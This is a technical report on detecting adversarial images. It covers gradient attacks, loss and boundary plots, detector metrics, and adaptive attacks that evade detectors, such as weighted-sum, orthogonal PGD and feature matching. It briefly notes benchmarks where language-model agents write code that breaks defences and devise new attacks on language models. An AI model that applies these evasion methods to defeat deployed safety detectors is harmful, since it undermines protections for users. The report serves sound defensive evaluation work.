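# Detecting adversarial images with plots of loss, distance and projections, and how the plots fare against adaptive attackers

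## Adversarial inputs, detectors and the plots used to tell them apart

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "deer" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but a small, well-chosen change to a photograph can make them return the wrong label. An image altered to mislead the classifier is called an adversarial input, and any other image is a benign input. The alteration can be too small to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a standard network mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Because people cannot spot such images by eye, researchers have tried to detect them by plotting how the classifier behaves on and around them.

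The classifier first gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from a stated label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label. It is close to 0 when the probability is close to 1, equals 0.69 when the probability is one half, and has no upper limit. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while many attacks keep the weights fixed and change the image to raise it.

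An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of points where their logits are equal. A tie affects the label only where no third class has a higher logit, so the whole classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest logit. An adversarial input is a point close to a benign image but on the other side of this boundary.

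Researchers commonly use three measures of how close an adversarial image is to the original, all computed on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets an attacker alter every pixel a little. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

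### Four standard attacks

The attacks that recur in work on detection all use gradients, which show for each pixel value how a small change to it would move the loss or a logit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. It keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

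x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step at a smaller size, each time clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The loss rose, levelled off quickly and ended at nearly the same value each time, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

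*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) moves an image towards the nearest boundary in steps. Each step replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and moves the image to the closest boundary of that approximation. The steps repeat until the label changes, and the method then lengthens the total change by 2% to push the image past the boundary. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, its changes were four to five times smaller than those of FGSM.

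The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for the wrong label. In its L2 form the sum is ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where δ is the change to the image x and f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the attacker's target class. The value of f cannot fall below −κ, so once the target class leads by κ, the attack can lower the sum only by shrinking the change. When κ is 0, the target class only has to draw level. A binary search picks the constant c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value it tries, which makes this attack far slower than FGSM.

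*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which a more confident error requires a larger change to the image. Fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and PGD try to maximize the error within a given ε and usually push the image deep into the wrong class. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so DeepFool, and Carlini-Wagner with κ at 0, stop just across the boundary. With a large κ, Carlini-Wagner also goes deep into the wrong class. The names for fixed-budget attacks can mislead, because *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls them "maximum-confidence", referring to confidence in the wrong label, while *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls them "minimum-confidence", referring to confidence in the right one.

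### A linear example

These quantities all have exact formulas in a linear classifier. For example, a two-class classifier might give an image x with 3,072 values the score w·x + b. The score is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other, so the label flips when it drops below zero. Every weight in w is +0.01 or −0.01. A benign image scores 0.9, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.71 and a loss of 0.34.

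Now lower every value that has a positive weight by 8/255, and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. This is the FGSM step, and 8/255 is a common budget, eight levels on the 0 to 255 scale in which image files store brightness. Each value lowers the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. There are 3,072 of them, so together they lower it by about 0.96. The score falls from 0.9 to −0.06 and the label flips. (The sum assumes that no pixel is so close to black or white that it lacks room to move.)

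Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value moved up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the typical shift would be about 0.017.

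The shortest path to the boundary in L2 distance runs along w, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give its length as the score divided by the length of w. Here w has length 0.01 × √3072, about 0.554, so the boundary is 0.9 / 0.554 ≈ 1.62 away. The FGSM change has an L2 length of 1.74, slightly more than this minimum. An attacker who wanted to change as few values as possible would have to change at least 90 of them across the whole range from 0 to 1.

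Applying the same formulas to each attack gives the following positions.

| Input | L2 size of the change | Score afterwards | L2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign image | 0 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 1.62 | just under 0 | almost 0 |
| DeepFool | 1.66 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| FGSM or PGD, ε = 8/255 | 1.74 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.9 | 3.25 | −0.90 | 1.62 |
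| FGSM or PGD, ε = 16/255 | 3.48 | −1.03 | 1.85 |

FGSM and PGD share their rows because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so repeating the step leads to the same place. In a real network their results differ. The last column matters most for detection. DeepFool leaves the image about fifty times closer to the boundary than the benign original was, so measuring that distance would reveal the attack. With κ at 0.9, the altered image is exactly as far from the boundary as the original was, so the distance can't reveal the attack, but the change to the image is twice as large as DeepFool's.

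### Three kinds of plot

A cross-section shows the loss or the predicted class around a single input. To make one, a researcher picks two directions, runs the classifier on a grid of points in the plane they span, and draws the result as a surface or a coloured map. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) replaces the cross-entropy surface with a "decision surface" that equals zero where the right and the wrong prediction tie, because cross-entropy alone does not show where the label changes. A second kind of plot reduces each input to one number, its distance to a change of label, and compares the spread of that number for benign and adversarial inputs. The third kind, the projection, shows many inputs in one picture by mapping their thousands of coordinates to two. The coordinates may be pixels or internal features, which are the activations of the network's intermediate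 layers. In the projections of *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021), aeroplane pictures altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack gathered slightly outside the cluster of unaltered aeroplanes. A projection can stretch distances or place two distant points on the same spot, whereas a cross-section keeps true distances within its plane, as Paiton and colleagues stress.

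In this report, an image's edit distance is its distance to a change of label. The phrase has an older meaning for sequences such as text, which *RS-Del* (2023) defines as the smallest number of operations that turn one sequence into another. When the operations are deleting, inserting and substituting a symbol, this is the Levenshtein distance, which is 1 between "cat" and "cart" because they differ by one insertion. Work on text classifiers uses it to limit how much an attacker can change the text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), for instance, checks whether a label stays the same under every change of up to k characters. This older measure suits images badly, because a substitution counts the same whether a pixel changes by one level or from black to white.

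Below, edit distance means the size of the smallest change found that alters an image's label, measured in L2 unless another measure is named. The sequence measure keeps the name Levenshtein distance. A short program can compute the Levenshtein distance between two strings exactly, but for a deep network, a successful attack proves only that the decision boundary is no farther away than the point it reached. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) therefore uses attacks to obtain an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Different searches can give very different edit distances, so a value means little unless the search that produced it is named. For one image in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), an attack that minimised the loss for a wrong label within a distance limit ended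 0.494 away from the original, while a direct search for the boundary found a point only 0.178 away.

### From a plot to a detector

A detector is a rule that accepts or flags an input. Most detectors compute a score and flag everything beyond a threshold, but a person who reads a plot according to fixed instructions is also a detector. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge a detector on its own, since a rule that flags every input detects every attack.

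Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested detector networks trained to separate benign from adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% came with a false alarm rate of 40%. If 10 in 1,000 inputs were adversarial, such a detector would catch 7 of them and also flag 396 benign images.

Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also flags more benign ones. The AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs,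 so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in what a user most needs to know, which is how many attacks they catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate. A detector that scores 80% of adversarial inputs above every benign one and the other 20% below every benign one has an AUROC of 0.8, and it can catch 80% of attacks without a false alarm. A detector that scores 20% of benign inputs above every adversarial one and the rest below also has an AUROC of 0.8, but it catches no attacks until it flags 20% of benign inputs.

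None of these figures can be measured for a plot until someone states a rule for reading it. Observing that the adversarial images look different is not enough, but a rule such as "flag the image if its edit distance is below 0.1" has a false alarm rate, which may turn out to be bad. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, go from plot to rule using traces of the power that a microcontroller draws while it runs a classifier. The trace of one adversarial image was nearly indistinguishable from that of one benign image. Averages over 150 traces of each kind differed visibly, but an attacker typically submits an image only once, so the averaged plot could not serve as a detector. Their rule compares a single trace with a benign baseline using a t-test, which checks whether a measurement departs from an expected mean, and flags the input if the p-value is below 0.00001. Across 318,400 benign and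 adversarial inputs, the latter made with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. Such rates apply to the attacks tested, and an attacker who designs inputs to evade the rule itself can change them.

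## How an attacker adapts to a detector

When a detector protects a classifier, an attacker needs an altered image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and builds images that meet both conditions.

Carlini and Wagner sort attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists and attacks the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and all its trained parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and its training method, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data.

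Limited knowledge is often enough for an attacker, because an image that fools one network tends to fool others trained for the same task. The attacker can train a substitute and attack that. Carlini and Wagner simulated this on MNIST with a detector that was a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. They trained two copies on different halves of the data, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. The attack transferred over 98% of the time, with an average L2 change of 5.3. Between two classifiers without a detector, it also transferred over 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.1. With full access, the attacker needed a change of only 2.26 with the detector and 2.05 without it. Secrecy therefore forced the attacker to change the images more, but the increase was about the same with or without a detector.

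If an attacker can fool a detector, so can any attacker who knows more about it. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Six were much less effective than their papers had suggested, even against a zero-knowledge attacker who used the Carlini-Wagner method. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's internal features, caught 99% of images made with FGSM and another simple attack. Against the Carlini-Wagner method, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of benign images.

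Attackers with perfect knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. Five detectors made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Let g(x) be the detector's score for an image, where a higher score is more suspicious, and let τ be the threshold above which it flags the image. If L is the loss for the correct label y, the attacker's problem is:

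maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) ≤ τ

PGD can easily enforce the limit on size by clipping the image back into range after each step. The limit on g is harder to enforce because the detector is often a neural network itself, and no simple formula gives the nearest image that it would accept. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) gives this as the reason detectors are harder to evaluate than plain classifiers.

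The usual way round it is to move the detector's score into the objective as a penalty:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · g(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much evading the detector matters relative to fooling the classifier. If λ is too small, the attack fools the classifier but the detector flags the image, and if it is too large, the image passes the detector but keeps its correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste" because the attack uses up its budget satisfying one condition by a wide margin while the other remains unmet. The best λ can also change during a search, in which case no fixed value works throughout. A weighted-sum attack may therefore fail because of a poor λ rather than a strong detector.

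Carlini and Wagner mostly avoided a separate weight by merging the classifier and the detector into one model. They added "adversarial" as an extra class and gave it a logit that exceeds all the others exactly when the detector would flag the image. They then ran their usual attack on the merged model, aiming for a wrong class other than "adversarial".

The merged attack worked on several detectors but failed on one that used dropout, which switches off random units in the network. That detector runs an image through the network about 30 times with different units off, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images from the merged attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's use of probabilities. These vary over several orders of magnitude, while logits vary over about one, so gradient descent could not balance the terms of the objective.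 They then chose several random versions of the network, held them fixed, and looked for an image to which all of them would give the same wrong label. If the versions agree, the outputs vary too little for the detector to flag the image. With the same knowledge of the same detector, the attack with this new objective succeeded 98% of the time.

Bryniarski and colleagues dropped the weighted sum altogether. In their selective form, each step serves one condition. If the image still has the wrong label for the attacker's purposes, the step works on the classifier, and otherwise it works on the detector. The two gradients can pull in opposite directions, however, and then each step undoes the one before it. The orthogonal form removes the conflict. If a is the gradient for the condition that the attack is working on and b is the gradient for the other, the step follows

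a − (a·b / b·b) b

which is a without its component along b. With a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1), for example, the step points along (2, 2). This is at right angles to b, so a small step barely affects the other condition.

They attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They tried both forms of the attack on three, but only the orthogonal form on the fourth, a slow detector based on pixel statistics. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier returned a wrong label picked at random in advance and the detector, set to a 5% false alarm rate, accepted the image. The table gives the results at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Where they tried both forms, it shows the better result.

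| What the detector relies on | Attack success in the original evaluation | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planted patterns that lure attacks towards a known signature | 2% | 100% |
| A second network that reads internal features | at most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a twin classifier that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% |
| Statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

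At a budget of about 8/255, the success rate was 100% on all four detectors. Neither form of the attack is always better. On the second detector in the table, the selective form reached 83% at the small budget and the orthogonal form only 37%, so an evaluator who tried only the orthogonal form could have overestimated the detector's robustness.

Feature matching uses a single objective to fool both the classifier and the detector. The attacker picks a benign image x* from another class and alters x until its features at some layer h are close to those of x*, by minimising ‖h(x + δ) − h(x*)‖. Everything computed from those features, including the label and the score of any detector that reads them, is then about the same as for x*. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found this effective against many detectors. It may fail against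 a detector that reads earlier layers or raw pixels.

All these methods need gradients, but some detectors contain a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding or counting. This can cause gradient masking, where the gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial images still exist nearby. An attacker can run the real step when computing the output and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation. If the step only removes noise from the image, the attacker can often ignore it when computing the gradient. If the step involves randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Where no approximation works, the attacker can turn to some attacks that need only the classifier's outputs.

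Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the pixel-statistics detector, which counts rounded differences between neighbouring pixels, using a smooth approximation of the counts. They also replaced its decision rule with a small neural network, so the 99% in the table is more direct evidence against the statistics than against the complete published detector.

Defenders can use adaptive attacks too. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes training a detector on images that attacks generate against it. The training is a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. The strength of the attack used in training limits how robust the detector can become. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that added a new idea to adversarial training, where a network learns from attacked images, were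 less robust than adversarial training alone.

### The cost of evasion

A detector that attackers can evade may still be of some use if evasion forces them to make larger changes. We can measure this with the linear classifier from the previous section, which gives a benign image a score of 0.9 and weights each of the image's 3,072 values by +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 30.72ε, so the label flips at ε = 0.9 / 30.72, or about 7.5/255.

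If we add a detector that flags any image in which one of 572 particular values has changed, the attacker changes only the other 2,500, which lowers the score by 25ε. The label now flips at ε = 0.9 / 25 = 0.036, or about 9.2/255.

The evasion ratio is the size of the smallest change found that fools both the classifier and the detector, divided by the size of the smallest change found that fools the classifier alone. Here it is 9.2 / 7.5, or about 1.23. The ratio depends on the measure of distance, and in L2 it is only 1.80 / 1.62, or 1.11.

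Whether such an increase matters depends on the budget. The detector stops the attack at 8/255, where changing 2,500 values can lower the score by only 0.78, but it gives no protection at 10/255. A paper that tested only at 8/255 could truthfully report that no adaptive attack succeeded. To stop the attack at budgets up to 16/255, the detector would have to monitor more than half of the image, about 1,640 values.

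An attacker can evade a detector with an even smaller change to the image if the detector reduces the values it watches to one number. Suppose it adds half of the 572 watched values, subtracts the other half, and flags the image if the total changes. If the choice of signs is unrelated to the classifier's weights, about half of the attacker's changes raise the total and half lower it, so they cancel. The attacker can then use all 3,072 values again, and the change needed is about the same size as it would be without a detector.

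For several of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner measured the average L2 change their attack needed with and without the detector. The ratios are calculated from these measurements.

| Detector | Dataset | Classifier alone | With detector | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
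| Network that reads internal features | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| Density of internal features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |

The density detector flags an image whose internal features lie far from those of training images with the same label. It helped on MNIST, where evading it took a change of 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10 it was useless even against attackers who did not know about it, because it scored 80% of the adversarial images as more typical than the benign images they came from. The dropout detector raised the change needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, which is still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

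A detector that catches most zero-knowledge attacks may still be easy to evade. One of the ten methods blurs each image by averaging 3-by-3 blocks of pixels before classifying it. The blur restored the correct label for 80% of the images from an attacker who did not expect it. But a blur is equivalent to one more layer at the front of the network, and when Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included, they did not have to change the images any more than they did without the blur.

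### Adaptive tests that fell short

Almost no defence paper in 2017 reported an adaptive attack on its own method. By 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did. To find out whether these tests were any good, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one. Some were classifiers meant to be robust in themselves, and others were detectors, including one based on log-odds and the two-criterion detector of Hu and colleagues. Under the new attacks, most of the defences did no better than a baseline model. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

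The original tests failed for several reasons. Many papers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others left part of the defence out of the attack, such as a step that processes the image before classification. Others added so many terms to the attack's objective that it became hard to optimise. Some relied on gradients that the defence had made useless. For example, one of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and its gradient doesn't show how to change the image to fool the classifier.

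A deeper fault, according to Tramèr and colleagues, is an objective whose best value does not correspond to a successful attack. The weighted sum can have this fault. With λ = 1 and a detection threshold of 0, an altered image with a loss of 12 and a detector score of 5 has a total of 12 − 5 = 7. Another, with a loss of 2 and a score of −1, has a total of 2 − (−1) = 3. The second image succeeds, since a loss of 2 is enough for a wrong label and the detector accepts it. The detector flags the first, yet even a perfect optimiser would select it, so more computing time cannot fix the test.

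The attacks in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced. The paper claims only that the published tests gave no good reason to believe in the ideas behind the thirteen defences, not that those ideas are worthless.

### Automating the attack

No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests that claim with language models that write and run code. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, including detectors, and 24 more from a self-study course whose code is deliberately easy to read. A model gets the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less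 than half its accuracy on the originals.

Their agent works in four stages, as a human attacker would. It gets the defended classifier to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM to check whether the gradient is useful, and extends FGSM to an attack with many steps. In the first version of the benchmark, the best model on published code got 31 of the 51 defences to run and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the remedy. Some failures had little to do with robustness. No model beat any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that were not in that version.

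The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores. A combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the course exercises, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. In related work on language models, *Claudini* reports that AI agents with a library of over 30 known attacks and a scoring program devised new attack algorithms that outperformed the existing ones.

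The claim of 2020 still holds in that evaluators have no fixed attack they can run unchanged against every detector, since the agents also write new code for each defence. But a person no longer has to do all of that work. In the first version of the benchmark, an automated attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so the developer of a new detector can afford to try one before publishing. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the agents often got stuck on software.

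### Detection and classification are nearly equally hard

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although many researchers had turned to detection because it looked easier. The proof treats classifier and detector as one system that either returns a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on a benign image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still returns the correct label. Anyone who has such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

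Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to a point z. If the system accepts z, the construction returns the system's label for z. If the system rejects z, the construction searches all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that image. The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, and within that distance every accepted image has the correct label.

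Conversely, a classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust to changes of up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. To get past the detector, an attacker who may move an image x by up to ε would need to find an image where the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything within ε/2. That region includes the midpoint between x and the attacker's image. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly and the detector rejects the attacker's image.

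This second rule sets a threshold on edit distance, but uses the exact distance to the boundary rather than the distance an attack finds. In the linear example with ε = 8/255, the benign image is 7.5/255 from the boundary in L-infinity distance, so it passes the threshold of ε/2 = 4/255. The FGSM image is only 0.5/255 past the boundary, so the rule rejects it. How well the rule works depends entirely on the classifier, because the rule also rejects benign images that lie within ε/2 of the boundary.

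Both constructions ignore computing time. Searching every image within ε/2 is infeasible for a deep network, so the proof does not yield a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to judge whether a claim is plausible. Suppose a paper reports a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% against changes of up to 8/255, for a classifier that mislabels 5% of benign images. Even if these errors all fall on different images, the system handles at least 85% of images correctly. The reported rates therefore imply that a classifier, however slow, can be 85% accurate under changes of up to 4/255. The best result on CIFAR-10 that Tramèr knew of, without extra training data, was about 79%.

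Tramèr applied this check to fourteen published detectors, and the results for twelve of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector's results imply 75% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. But passing the check proves little. The log-odds detector passed, with an implied accuracy of 66% against 79% for the best known classifier, yet it is one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken.

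The argument does not rule out every good detector. Nobody has ruled out that a classifier could be made robust by giving it unlimited computing power when it classifies an image. If it could, a fast detector might exist at ε without any fast classifier at ε/2. Tramèr doubts this because the evidence so far suggests that robustness is limited by training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. This is a judgement about current methods, not part of the proof. The proof also requires a true distance metric, so it does not cover stickers or patches whose size is measured by the number of adjoining pixels.

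The factor of two is also a real advantage for detection. Among defences with a mathematical guarantee, Tramèr compares a classifier that is 39% accurate under changes of up to 4/255 with a detector that is 37% accurate under changes of up to 8/255. The detector covers twice the distance at about the same accuracy, as expected from the proof.

### Checks on an adaptive test

Testing a detector against an "adaptive attack" does not by itself show that the detector is robust. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that reads internal features at four depths of a network and can move from one classifier to another. It was tested with four attacks that use the weighted sum, all limited to 8/255 and with both weights fixed at 1. The average AUROC was 0.877. It was 0.836 against single-step FGSM and 0.912 against a 100-step attack, so the much longer search was easier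 to detect.

The longer search evaded the detector less well than a single step, although with the same budget it should do at least as well. The cause may be perturbation waste, in which the extra steps make the label ever more wrong instead of helping the image evade the detector. It may also be that the detector had learned from images made with ten steps of PGD, which may resemble the output of longer attacks. Either way, 0.877 is probably not the worst that an attacker could do, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for stronger adaptive attacks.

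The following checks draw on the recommendations of Carlini and Wagner and on the failures described above.

- The attacker has full knowledge of the detector, and the attack covers the whole defence, including any processing before or after the classifier.
- The paper states the objective, and its best value is an image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. If there is a weight λ, the evaluators tried many values or also used a method that needs none.
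- More steps do not make the attack worse. If they do, something is wrong with the objective or the optimiser.
- Where the detector has a random or non-differentiable part, the evaluators averaged over the randomness or approximated the part, and they also tried an attack that uses no gradients.
- The attack succeeds when the budget is very large. Tramèr found a detector whose paper claimed success on MNIST against L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could simply swap in another image, so the attack in the paper must have been weak.
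- The paper gives detection rates at a stated false alarm rate, preferably 1%, and reports the cost of evasion at more than one budget.
- The results cover more than MNIST.
- The code is public, so that other people can try to do better. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied came without code, even after they asked for it, and they had to rebuild those detectors before they could attack them.

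## Cross-sections of loss and class around one input

A cross-section shows how a classifier's output changes as an image moves in two directions. Researchers first used such plots to study training, and varied the network's weights rather than the image. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Yu, Liu and colleagues compared the two uses on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same design. Both were about 90% accurate on benign images. Under attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 44.7% for the adversarially trained one. When the researchers varied the weights, the two loss surfaces looked much alike. When they varied the pixels, the ordinary network had a steep, narrow valley around the image, and the adversarially trained network had a wide, shallow one.

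### Drawing the plane

The plot needs an image x and two directions a and b, each of them a list of 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image.

1. Divide a by its own length, which gives a direction u of length 1.
2. Subtract from b the part that runs along u, which leaves b − (b·u)u, and divide the result by its length to get v.
3. For every pair of numbers i and j on a grid, build the image x + i·u + j·v and run the classifier on it.
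4. Colour the point (i, j) by the predicted class, by the loss or by some other number.

Step 2 is one round of the Gram-Schmidt process and uses the same subtraction as the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues. For example, if a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), then u is (0.6, 0.8). The part of b along u is 0.6u. Subtracting it from b leaves (0.64, −0.48), and scaling that to length 1 gives v = (0.8, −0.6). Without this step, the plot would show a and b at right angles even when they are not, so its distances would be wrong. A grid of 101 by 101 points takes 10,201 runs of the classifier.

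Some grid points have pixel values below 0 or above 1, so they are not images. Paiton and colleagues shade these areas. Other researchers clip the values back into range, but clipping alters only some pixels and so changes the direction of movement. Paiton and colleagues tested an earlier clipping method on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of its supposedly perpendicular directions was still exactly perpendicular.

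The units on the axes also differ between papers. Yu and colleagues change every pixel by one brightness level per step, so their axes show L-infinity distance directly. Paiton and colleagues use L2 distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, one of Yu and colleagues' steps has an L2 length of √3072/255, or about 0.22.

### Loss, class or decision surface

The simplest plot colours each point by the class the classifier assigns it. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that draws this plot with the gradient direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other. The plot shows where the label changes, but not how close the classifier is to changing it at any other point.

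No contour line in a plot of cross-entropy marks the decision boundary. With ten classes, the label is always right when the loss is below 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. Above 2.30, that probability is below one tenth, so the label is always wrong. Between these values, the label may be right or wrong.

Yu and colleagues therefore plot what they call the decision surface:

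S(x) = Z(x)ₜ − max { Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ t }

Z(x)ₜ is the logit of the correct class t, and the second term is the highest logit among the other classes. S is positive where the predicted label is right, negative where it is wrong and zero on the boundary. In the linear example, S is the score w·x + b.

Their other reason for preferring the decision surface is that cross-entropy is almost flat wherever the classifier is confident. In a two-class problem, a lead of 10 in the logits gives a loss of about 0.00005, and a lead of 20 gives about 0.000000002. Both would look like zero on a colour scale, and much of the plot would be blank. The decision surface takes the values 10 and 20 at these points, so its slope remains visible.

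### Random, gradient and adversarial directions

Yu and colleagues drew four cross-sections around one image, changing only the vertical axis. In the first, the axis was a random direction. In the other three, it was the sign of the gradient of the loss for the correct class, the loss for the least likely class or the Carlini-Wagner objective. The decision boundary was far from the image along the random axis, but along each gradient axis the contour lines were densely packed, and a change of one brightness level per pixel could cross the boundary.

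The linear classifier from the first section shows how large this difference can be. Its benign image has a score of 0.9, and its weight vector w has length 0.554, so the boundary is 0.9 / 0.554 = 1.62 away along w. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically makes an angle with w whose cosine is about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Moving a distance of 1 in that direction changes the score by 0.554 × 0.018 ≈ 0.01, so the boundary is typically about 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 away.

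Two valid images can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart, which is the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. A plane through two random directions gets slightly closer to the boundary than one direction alone, because it also covers their combinations. But the best direction in such a plane typically reaches the boundary at about 64, which is still outside that range. The plot would therefore show a single colour, even though an imperceptible change to the image can flip its label.

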